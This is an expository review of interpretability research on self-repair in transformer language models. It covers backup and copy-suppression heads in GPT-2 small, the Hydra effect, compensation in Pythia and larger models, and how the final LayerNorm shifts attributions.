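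This form of circularity matters less for the claim that backup heads take over, because it would have produced a different result. If removing the primary heads had only its automatic effect, the margin would have fallen by 2.519. The margin fell by only 0.284, so something else must explain why the drop was so small.

A different circularity affects the backup heads. Wang and colleagues chose them for their direct effect after the primary heads were ablated, so their high attribution after the ablation is partly a result of how they were selected. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this problem, because a head chosen for its behaviour in the ablated model will tend to behave the same way again.

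Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list without looking at any ablation of the primaries. They began with heads that attend from the last token to the correct name and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest attributions in the intact model turned out to be 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They then excluded any head whose attribution came close to the weakest of these, which left five weak contributors. Three were documented backups, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6.

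When the researchers removed the primaries, the direct contribution of these five heads rose by 0.187, compared with 0.047 for control heads that came from the same layers and whose ablation had a similar effect in the intact model. The selection used no data from the ablated model, so it can't have produced the difference. The 44% in the balance sheet also seems too low for backups in a wider sense, since heads 11.1 and 11.6 are counted there among the other 133.

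### Head 10.6

Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as an example of a backup head. At the last token of the intact model, it put 0.29 of its attention on the right name but added only 0.07 to the margin. After they ablated the primary heads, it added 0.21. A randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero, at 0.01.

These figures are typical of the group. Based on the totals in the balance sheet, the eight backup heads have an average attribution of 0.07 before the ablation and 0.21 after it. An average backup head replaces only about 6% of the attribution the primary heads lost, so no single backup takes over the way the name might suggest.

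A head can put much of its attention on the right name and still contribute little to the margin, because the margin is a difference and whatever the head copies from "John" counts against what it copies from "Mary". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head raises a name's logit by 0.8 per unit of attention on that name. With 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.20 on "John", it would add 0.07 to the margin. If the attention shifted to 0.36 and 0.10, it would add 0.21. A moderate shift in attention could therefore triple the attribution. Attribution alone is not enough to tell whether this happened.

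Of the three primaries, only 9.6 and 9.9 come before head 10.6. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, altered those two heads and found no clear response. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. They moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values towards their values on the partner sentence, rather than deleting them. At the halfway point, the outputs no longer distinguish between the two names. To measine what a later head contributed at each step, they replaced its output with its output on the partner sentence and measured how much the margin fell.

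The fitted contribution of head 10.6 rose by only 0.012 logits (standard error 0.007) between the normal values and the halfway point. Four of the other five documented backups in layers 10 and 11 responded clearly, and the largest response was in 11.2, whose contribution rose by 0.127 logits. Head 11.6 also responded clearly, with a rise of 0.058 logits.

The two results for 10.6 aren't strictly contradictory. The halfway outputs still contain everything the two sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, while zero ablation removes that too. Head 10.6 may be responding to the loss of this shared information. The measures also differ, because replacing a head's output changes what later heads do, and attribution doesn't measure this effect. Ahmad and colleagues add that when they analysed the same experiment with a different reference convention, all ten of the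 circuit's heads in layers 10 and 11 responded. The tripling of 10.6 under zero ablation may therefore not carry over to gentler interventions.

### Removing the primaries by degrees

If the backups replace what the primaries supply, their response should grow with the amount removed. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing one, two and then all three primaries, starting with the one whose ablation had the largest effect. They tracked the size of the backups' outputs relative to the intact model, and the further loss of margin from ablating a single backup, averaged over all eight.

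The backup heads' outputs grew by 3% after one primary head was removed, 8% after two and 15% after three. Removing a backup head lowered performance by an average of 0.046 logits in the intact model, and by 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 logits after one, two and three primary heads were removed. The outputs of random heads grew by less than 1%, and removing one did not lower performance more than it did in the intact model.

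They also kept all three primaries in place and scaled their outputs down together:

| Share of the primaries' output removed | Margin | Size of backups' outputs | Average cost of losing one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures of the backups rise in almost equal steps, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. Ahmad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own experiment. They argue that later heads are always coupled to the primaries, each with a fixed strength, and that an ablation only makes the coupling visible. For seven of the ten heads they tested, a straight line fit the response well, and each of the seven contributed more as the primaries' signal weakened. They acknowledge that their data show a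 smooth response but don't establish that it is linear.

Gong and colleagues tracked the size of output vectors, which doesn't indicate their direction, and the performance lost when a head is removed, which also reflects how later components change in response. Neither quantity is an attribution, but comparing them with the attributions is still informative. With all three primaries gone, the backups' outputs are 15% larger on average, but their combined attribution almost triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. If the outputs had only grown, without changing direction, the total would have risen to about 0.65, apart from any change in the normalisation scale. Most of the rise must therefore come from a change in what the backups write.

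The average drop from losing one backup head, 0.10, is also only about half of the average attribution, 0.21. The rest of the model seems to make up for part of the loss, much as it does for the primary heads.

### Why the loss exceeds the 5% of 2022

The margin fell by 11% (0.28 logits) in the balance sheet, compared with 5% (about 0.18 logits) in the original experiment.

Part of the gap arises because the loss is expressed as a percentage. Wang and colleagues started from a margin of 3.56 and Gong and colleagues from 2.57, so a loss of 0.18 would have been 7% of the smaller margin. The starting margins probably differ because of the prompts. Gong and colleagues used a single template in which the right name always comes first. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, with the names in either order, and some of their sentences end with one person saying something to the other instead of giving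 an object. The loss also depends on the exact sample. In Gong and colleagues' scaling experiment, removing the primaries completely lowered the margin by 0.226 logits, or 9%.

The type of ablation is another likely cause. The mean ablation used in 2022 kept the constant part of each primary head's output, which later components may depend on, whereas zero ablation removes that part too.

Mean ablation has its own irregularity, because it can be mild on one sentence and extreme on another. Ahmad and colleagues placed it on their scale, using averages over their own sentence pairs. For both 9.6 and 9.9, the typical replacement was close to the halfway point between the two names. But for 40% of the pairs, the replacement for 9.6 lay outside the range between the head's normal value and its value on the partner sentence. For 9.9, this happened in 8% of pairs. An average loss of 5% doesn't show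 this variation. Zero-ablating the primaries on the 2022 sentences would show how much of the difference between 5% and 11% is due to the prompts and how much to the ablation.

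## Negative heads that stop suppressing the answer

Much of the gain that Gong and colleagues measured outside the documented backups probably belongs to the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

Wang and colleagues speculated in 2022 that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. A year later, McDougall and colleagues worked out most of what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Their explanation predicts that the head will suppress the answer less when the primary heads are missing.

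### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues call the head's behaviour copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends back to that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war". Components before head 10.7 favour a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", so "war" ends up with the higher logit. In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 small predicts a second "love" if they ablate the head.

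In the Mary and John sentence, 10.7 suppresses the right answer because 9.6 and 9.9 have already written towards "Mary" by the time it runs, and "Mary" is in the text. This behaviour doesn't depend on names or grammar. The head does something similar with repeated sequences of random tokens, where it suppresses the correct next token more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. On ordinary text it lowers the model's average error, although it harms predictions almost as often as it improves them.

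To study the head's output, McDougall and colleagues used its weights to calculate how attending to only one token would change every logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

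A head sets its attention by comparing a query, which it computes from the residual stream at the current position, with a key from each position it can attend to. McDougall and colleagues gave head 10.7 a query made only from one token's row of the unembedding matrix, as if the model were predicting that token and nothing else. They compared this query with the keys for the whole vocabulary, and for 95.72% of tokens the best match was the token's own key.

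GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so a head that only matches identical tokens might also pass this test. The researchers therefore repeated it with queries made from the tokens' embeddings after the first MLP. The results differed enough to suggest that head 10.7 responds to predictions and doesn't merely match identical tokens.

Both calculations use artificial inputs. To test the explanation on real text, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's direct effect except copy suppression. They kept what the head moved from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that only the part that lowered the source token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

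effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the whole direct effect mean-ablated)

Restricting both the sources and the output gave 76.9%. Restricting only the sources gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so the description of the output loses more than the description of the attention.

The 76.9% is limited evidence for copy suppression, because the restrictions on sources and outputs also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. Copy suppression explained only 45% of the head's effect when measured by the absolute change in the model's error on each token. Still, head 10.7 scored higher on the main measure than any other head in layers 9 to 11, and the weights support the copy suppression account.

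### Why the attribution rises

The effect of head 10.7 on the margin depends, like that of head 10.6, on how differently it attends to the two names. If the head lowers a name's logit by k for each unit of attention on that name, its attribution is roughly

−k × (attention on "Mary" − attention on "John")

If k = 4, an invented figure, and the head puts 0.5 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", its attribution is −1.6. If the primary heads are missing and "Mary" no longer stands out as the predicted word, the head's attention might become 0.2 on each name. Its attribution is then zero, even though it still lowers each name's logit by 0.8.

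McDougall and colleagues found this kind of levelling when they replaced only the negative heads' input from the primaries with what the primaries write on a sentence with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave the right name only 0.08 more attention than the wrong one, and for head 11.10 the difference was 0.0006. The negative heads therefore attend more to the right name almost entirely because of what the primaries write.

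The attribution can become positive. If the remaining components slightly favour "John", copy suppression will act on "John" instead and raise the margin. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 began to help after they ablated the primary heads, even if the head never started copying "Mary".

Head 11.10 is harder to predict because it comes after 10.7. When 10.7 suppresses a word, less of the prediction remains for 11.10 to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that 11.10 often compensates when they ablate 10.7, so one negative head can back up another. Removing the primaries therefore affects 11.10 in two opposite ways. It weakens the prediction of "Mary", which gives 11.10 less to suppress, but it also makes 10.7 suppress less, which leaves more for 11.10.

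### The negative heads' share of the repair

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to self-repair on the Mary and John task. For every head downstream of the primaries, they plotted the attribution after the ablation, y, against the attribution in the intact model, x. A head that doesn't respond lies on the line y = x, and a head whose attribution rises lies above it. The head's share of self-repair is

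share = (y − x) / Σ (y − x)

with the sum taken over all the downstream heads. Together, 10.7 and 11.10 have a share of 39%.

In the toy model with heads A, B and N, suppose that removing A raises the attribution of backup head B from 0.33 to 1.50 and that of negative head N from −0.67 to −0.17. Their gains are 1.17 and 0.50, so N's share is 0.50 / 1.67, or 30%. If another head's attribution falls by 0.20, the net gain shrinks to 1.47 and N's share becomes 34%, although N's own gain is unchanged.

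The 39% is a share of the heads' net gain, not of what the primary heads had contributed, and the calculation excludes MLPs. If the same share applied to the 2.278 logits that the heads gained in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the negative heads would account for about 0.89, which is most of the 1.165 that came from outside the eight backups. This is only a rough estimate, because the two experiments may differ in their prompts and ablation method.

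It is also unclear which heads McDougall and colleagues ablated for the plot. In the main text they describe ablating all three primaries, but in the caption they mention only the two in layer 9 (9.6 and 9.9). The caption fits the method better. Head 10.7 is in the same layer as 10.0, so it is downstream of all the ablated heads only if 10.0 isn't one of them.

The difference matters for the 39% figure but hardly for 10.7. If the researchers ablated only 9.6 and 9.9, then 10.0 was still running and its own change may be part of the sum. Removing 10.0 too would have changed the inputs to 11.10 and to the backups in layer 11. It is therefore safest to read the 39% as an estimate for the loss of the two layer 9 heads.

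### Opposite reactions to the same loss

The backup heads in layers 10 and 11 mostly gain attribution in a different way from the negative heads.

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution in the intact model | Strongly negative | Usually small |
| Attention to the right name after the primaries are gone | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of attending to a name | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
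| Resulting change in attribution | Rises towards zero | Rises above zero |

McDougall and colleagues inferred from the model's weights that negative heads attend more to names that a primary head has copied, while backup heads attend less to them. For each of 141 names in the vocabulary, they calculated what a primary head writes when it copies that name and used the result as the query of a later head. They then ranked all 141 names by how strongly the later head would attend to them. The copied name ranked near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

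Removing the primary heads therefore shifts attention in opposite directions in backup and negative heads. Backup heads raise the logits of the names they attend to and negative heads lower them, so both shifts increase the margin and look the same in a chart that shows only the change in each head's attribution. This is why head 10.7, a negative head, appears among the supposed backups when researchers rank heads by that change.

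A head can also stop opposing the answer through a slightly different mechanism. In a version of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers trained, McDougall and colleagues found a head that suppressed the correct name less after they ablated earlier name movers. Unlike head 10.7, it had attended equally to both names in the intact model.

### What the backups respond to

One plausible hypothesis is that the backup heads respond to whether the model is already predicting "Mary". When it is, the residual stream would point along Mary's row of the unembedding matrix, and the backups would contribute only when that direction was missing.

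McDougall and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the output of the primary heads and head 10.7 into two parts, one along the correct name's row and one perpendicular to it. They included 10.7 because it interacts with head 11.10. They then changed the queries of later heads to reflect only one of the two parts, while holding the normalisation scale at its original value.

Removing the part along the right name's row had little effect on most of the backups' contributions to the margin. Whatever suppresses these heads must therefore lie largely in the other part, which adds nothing directly to the right name's logit. In a second experiment that supports this, the researchers added increasing amounts of 9.9's output to a backup's query, expecting the backup to attend less and less to the right name. The part along the name's row did not have this effect by itself.

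The negative heads respond to the predicted name but also to other information. Adding more of the right name's row to their queries made them attend to that name more. But when McDougall and colleagues broke down why head 10.7 attends to "Mary" rather than "John", the part of the primaries' output at right angles to Mary's row mattered slightly more than the part along it. On ordinary text, recalculating 10.7's attention from the predicted tokens' rows alone preserved only 25% of its effect. Allowing for related words, such as plurals and different capitalisation, and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%.

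McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that they had long believed the predicted token's row was the main input to 10.7's query, and that they discovered otherwise only by intervening on it. They still don't know what the remaining part represents, and suggest looking for it with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into more interpretable features.

The primaries' attribution therefore shows how much support is lost when they are removed, but it largely misses the signal that keeps the backups inactive. Ablating only the primaries' support for "Mary" might leave most of the backups unchanged, while ablating only the rest of their output might activate the backups even though the answer was still there. The backups make up for a missing answer, but its absence may not be what triggers them.

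### Telling a takeover from lifted suppression

Comparing a head's attribution before and after the ablation helps distinguish lifted suppression from a takeover. A move from −1.5 to −0.5 is lifted suppression or some other weakening of opposition, while a move from 0.1 to 1.1 suggests a takeover, even though both are changes of +1. The same caution applies to MLPs, since Rushing and Nanda found that some MLP neurons erase what earlier components wrote.

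However, the starting sign of a head's attribution isn't always enough to identify a negative head. Backup head 11.2 can look like one because it favours the wrong name in the intact model, but it does this by copying "John". If its attention moves to "Mary", it will copy "Mary" instead, and its attribution would cross zero because the head had begun to supply the answer. The attribution of head 10.7 can cross zero merely because the head suppresses "John" more than "Mary".

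Attributing each name's logit separately, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, can distinguish these cases. If a head takes over by copying, its contribution to Mary's logit is positive after the ablation and larger than before. A head that has only stopped suppressing "Mary" still contributes a negative or near-zero amount to that logit. The attention weights provide a further check, because a backup head should attend to "Mary" more than before, while a negative head should attend to it less.

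Whether lifted suppression counts as part of the hand-off is partly a matter of definition, but there is a reasonable case for including it. The margin is a sum, so removing one logit of opposition raises it as much as adding one logit of support, and predicting the model's behaviour after an ablation requires accounting for both. The negative heads' response is also tied to the primaries, as the levelling of the negative heads' attention shows, so it isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

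Suppose a model has one head that adds 3 logits towards the right name and a negative head that subtracts 1.2, leaving a margin of 1.8. If we remove the first head, the negative head has nothing to suppress and the margin falls to zero, so the model no longer scores the right name above the wrong one. But the margin has fallen by 1.8 instead of the 3 that the attribution predicted. This difference counts as 1.2 logits of repair, and the share formula attributes all of it to the negative head.

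Lifted suppression is therefore better counted as self-repair but not as a hand-off. The first head's net effect in this model was 1.8 logits, and its attribution of 3 left out the suppression it triggered. The same must be true to some extent of the primaries in GPT-2 small. But GPT-2 small keeps most of its margin after losing them, and heads that only stop suppressing "Mary" can't produce that margin. Other components have to be favouring the right name, and the backups are the largest source identified so far.

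## Compensation in Chinchilla, Pythia and later models

The backup heads in GPT-2 small could be a quirk of one small model or one narrow task, so researchers have looked for compensation on other kinds of text and in models up to about a hundred times as large. They often find it, but its size and source vary considerably between models, and only some of it looks like heads taking over from other heads.

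### Whole layers in a Chinchilla model

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right answer is "baseball". They tracked the logit of the model's own top prediction, minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rather than the margin between two answers.

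They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Importance by unembedding is direct logit attribution with the normalisation scale fixed at its value in the intact run. Importance by ablation is the drop in the logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. They used 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave very noisy results.

Ablation gave the smaller number for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to give the larger, since it removes a layer's direct contribution and should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where few later layers remain to respond.

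To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the attribution of every other layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the predicted word's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Many of the later MLPs, which had been lowering the predicted word's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation.

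For each ablation, they added up these changes over all the later attention layers and MLPs:

compensation = Σ (attribution after ablation − attribution before)

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower the final logit by about 0.6.

A layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost effect it restored. It is also poor evidence for backup attention, because at that depth almost all of the response came from MLPs that suppressed the prediction less. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

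The Hydra effect therefore shows that an attention layer can take over in a much larger model and on a different task, but it does not identify which heads are responsible. A layer's attribution is the sum of its heads' attributions, so the rise in layer 20 could come from one head or many, and some heads' attributions may have fallen.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads and used ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They define self-repair as

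self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Because they used resample ablation, the change in direct effect is close to the original direct effect with its sign reversed.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for 0.3 of the 0.5 logits the head supplied.

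A negative result can also indicate compensation when a head directly lowers the right token's logit. Suppose the head's direct effect is −0.4 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 because the rest of the model has cancelled most of the improvement. If the head's direct effect is positive, a negative result means that later components performed worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

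They first applied the formula to Pythia-1B, using a million tokens from The Pile, the collection of text that Pythia was trained on. They ablated each head separately, averaged the results over all the tokens, and plotted one point per head, with its direct effect on the horizontal axis and the change in logit on the vertical axis. The line y = −x marks where a head would lie if nothing compensated for its loss. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the possibilities are as follows (the second row is their example and the others are invented):

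| Change in logit | Self-repair | Position of the point | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | On the line y = −x | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Between the line and the horizontal axis | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | On the horizontal axis | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Above the horizontal axis | Repair exceeds the original effect |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Below the line | Breakage |

The vertical distance from the line up to the point is the self-repair.

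Many heads in Pythia-1B lay between the line and the axis, including some in the last layer. Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalisation can compensate for removing one. A point above the line is therefore not enough to show that a backup head exists.

Repair also varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but on some tokens the repair exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so the right token's logit rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it. For the other two heads, the direct effect and the change in logit had no clear relation. Some of this variation may be noise from the resampling.

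"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" concludes that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fits the data. Repair percentages are also unreliable when a head's direct effect is small. If the direct effect on a token is 0.01 and the measured repair is 0.05, the repair rate is 500%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. To avoid this, the paper also includes an analysis restricted to the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many later-layer heads in several model families were still partly repaired on those tokens.

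### Primary and backup as temporary roles

Rushing and Nanda observed that GPT-2 small's backup heads also move names in ordinary text, which is a reason to doubt that primary and backup heads are two fixed types. The labels may describe what the heads do on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and a head that contributes little there may contribute a lot on other text.

McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that compensation exists, since nobody ablates a model in normal use and robustness to ablation looks like a waste of parameters. They guessed that compensation might help during training if an update sometimes breaks a component. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it could be a side effect of how models divide computation among their components.

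Their suggestion is called the iterative inference hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess at the output, and each layer reduces the error in that guess. Heads in several layers can do the same job. For the Mary and John sentence, the account would go like this:

1. An early component writes a signal that a name needs to be moved.
2. The first capable head to receive the signal moves the name, and its output also marks the job as done.
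3. Later heads that could have moved the name receive that mark and stay inactive.
4. If the first head is ablated, the original signal is still in the stream without the mark, so a later head moves the name.

Several observations fit this explanation. Models build up their predictions gradually and remain fairly accurate when the last layer is removed. The backup heads also respond to the primary heads' input, which suggests that the same signal drives both groups.

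Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that respond to their own output. They added a head's output to the residual stream that feeds the same head, then ran the head again. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the more of its output they added, the smaller its direct effect became. A head like this may be writing a signal that its task is done. Other heads contributed more after receiving their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

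There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that two common types of head are not repaired: those that copy information from the previous token, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They also point out that some tasks require several heads in sequence, such as the layer 7 and 8 heads that steer the primary heads away from "John". Such a sequence is hard to repeat in every layer.

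Rushing and Nanda describe the primary heads as coming earlier than the backups, but this only partly matches the order of the heads in GPT-2 small. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 don't come after any of the primary heads, so the idea that later heads back up earlier ones can apply only to the backups in layers 10 and 11.

If the backup heads were correcting an error in the current guess, they should respond to how strongly the residual stream already predicts "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that removing this part of the primary heads' output had little effect on most of the backups. That result fits better with a separate signal that the answer has already been supplied. In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues blocked the output of the main answer-supplying heads from reaching selected backups, but let it reach the rest of the network. The backups' attributions barely changed or fell slightly,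 although they had risen when the same heads were ablated completely. If there is a signal, the backups don't seem to receive it directly from the heads they replace, though it may reach them through other components.

Work on newer models suggests that a layer can partly cancel the previous layer's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it. Scaling one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

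This supports the general picture of a model revising its prediction across layers, but layers that undo recent work are different from backup heads that take over from primary ones. GPT-2, where the backup heads were found, doesn't show the pattern. The pattern is also strongest in the first two thirds of the network, while heads with large direct effects tend to come later. Finally, cosine similarity between whole outputs doesn't show what happens along the answer direction.

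### The Mary and John task in larger models

Gupta and colleagues traced attribution after ablation in newer and larger models, using the same kind of sentence as the GPT-2 small experiments. The six Pythia models in their main comparison have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, the researchers zeroed enough of the heads that supply the correct name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured, on 2,000 new sentences, where direct contributions increased in the rest of the model.

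| Model | Contribution removed | Weaker suppression | Net gain of other heads | Net gain of MLPs | Normalisation | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
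| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

A negative loss in the last column means the margin grew. The three smallest models repaired slightly more than all of the damage, while the two largest repaired about a third of it.

The attributions differ among the three smallest models, although their margins behave alike. In the 410M model, most of the repair came from heads that stopped suppressing the answer. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of it came from other heads contributing more, which looks much more like backup heads taking over. In the models from 2.8B upwards, other heads replaced only about a tenth of what was removed.

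Even in the 1B and 1.4B models, the "other heads" include answer-supplying heads that the researchers left in place, so some of the gain may come from heads that were already active.

Compensation also declined with model size when Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits instead of zeroing their outputs. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, the share of the lost contribution that reached the margin rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%, though not steadily.

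Part of the explanation may be that larger models suppress the answer less. The suppressing heads subtracted the equivalent of 25% of the intact margin in the 410M model, compared with about 5% in the 12B model, so the 12B model had less suppression to remove. This doesn't explain why the other heads contribute so little. The table also has only one trained model of each size, so the sharp change between 1.4B and 2.8B could be an accident of those training runs. Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for head 9.9 grew as the model was fine-tuned on indirect-object sentences.

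The repair of about a third in Pythia-6.9B is compatible with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size, because they ablated whole layers, used factual prompts, and tracked one logit instead of a margin.

### Recruitment or a standing response

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components are always coupled to earlier ones. If so, ablating a component does not recruit others to replace it. On their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were asked to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

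The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other small components contributed to the right verdict. They fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + slope × dose

At a dose of 1, the core neurons have their normal values. At 0, they no longer distinguish a true statement from a false one, and at −1 they have the values for the opposite verdict. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so those components contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 well. The researchers chose the 81 components for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the sample is not random.

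The straight lines are good evidence against a mechanism that turns on only after a component fails. But a negative slope fits two different cases. If a component's own contribution is 0 and its slope is −0.3, it contributes −0.3 in the intact model and 0 once the signal is gone, so it has only stopped opposing the answer. If its own contribution is 0.21 and its slope is −0.14, it goes from 0.07 to 0.21 and supplies more of the answer than before. These are the attributions of backup head 10.6 before and after the primaries are removed.

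Ahmad and colleagues call both kinds of component counterweights. Their account explains how a response can be present before any ablation, but the sign of the slope isn't enough to tell whether a component has taken over; that requires knowing its contribution at each dose. Their figures also include indirect effects, as in their GPT-2 small experiment.

### Induction heads in eight models

Gong and colleagues ran the broadest test, on eight models from six families: three sizes of Pythia, GPT-Neo-1.3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Backup heads have been documented only in GPT-2 small, so they had no list to check against for these models. They studied induction heads instead, using inputs in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice. A model with working induction heads can predict the second copy from the first.

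1. In each model, they identified the four strongest induction heads and treated them as the primaries.
2. They ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew once the four were gone.
3. They removed the four primaries and the ten highest-ranked heads together, and measured how much the log-probability of the repeated tokens fell on new sequences.
4. They divided this drop by the average drop when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

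The ratio was above 1 in all eight models, ranging from 1.9 to 6.6 in seven of them and reaching 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. As a harder comparison, the researchers removed the four primaries along with each model's next ten induction heads. Removing their own selection of heads did more damage in five of the eight.

This test measures the damage from removing all fourteen heads together, but does not trace attribution from the four primary heads to the other ten. Removing heads that contribute the same amount with or without the primary heads would also increase the damage, even though those heads had not taken over from the primary ones.

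The other rankings in the same experiment show that this concern is real. When Gong and colleagues chose the ten heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, the damage was greater than with their own method in three models and almost identical in a fourth. In Qwen2.5-7B, a gradient-based estimate from the intact model gave a ratio of 22.4, compared with 22.5 for their method. Neither ranking uses information about how a head responds to losing the primaries. Showing that some induction heads take over from others would require the attributions of the ten heads before and after removing only the four.

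## How the final normalisation changes attributions

An attention head's attribution can rise after an ablation even if the head writes the same vector as before. This is because every attribution is divided by the normalisation scale, and removing other heads usually makes that scale smaller.

Pythia-160M shows this effect in isolation because, in Pythia's parallel design, only the final LayerNorm comes after the last layer's heads. If the LayerNorm scale stayed the same, ablating one of these heads would lower the right token's logit by exactly the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the logit often falls by less. Zero-ablating one last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

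### A formula for the change

Let S be the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. Let w be the right token's row of the unembedding matrix, Δh the change in the ablated head's output, and ΔDE the change in its direct effect, measured at the old scale. Nothing else in the final stream r changes, so, leaving out the constant bias,

logit before = r · w / S

logit after = (r · w + Δh · w) / S′

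Here r · w is S times the old logit, and Δh · w is S times ΔDE. Substituting these and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The logit term is the gain from dividing everything by a smaller number, and the ΔDE term is the head's lost contribution, magnified by the same factor. A token's logit is often much larger than one head's direct effect, so a small change of scale can offset much of the loss.

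Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.3, and S/S′ is 1.05. Rescaling adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.315, so the logit rises by 0.185 even though the head's direct effect was positive. A ratio of 1.05 is realistic, since ablating a last-layer head shortened the residual stream by around 5% in one of Rushing and Nanda's examples.

The same formula holds when the logit is replaced by the margin between two tokens' logits. Rushing and Nanda point out that even a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a margin of 10. The same ratio would add only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average margin of 3.56 on the Mary and John task.

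Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair that comes from normalisation alone:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

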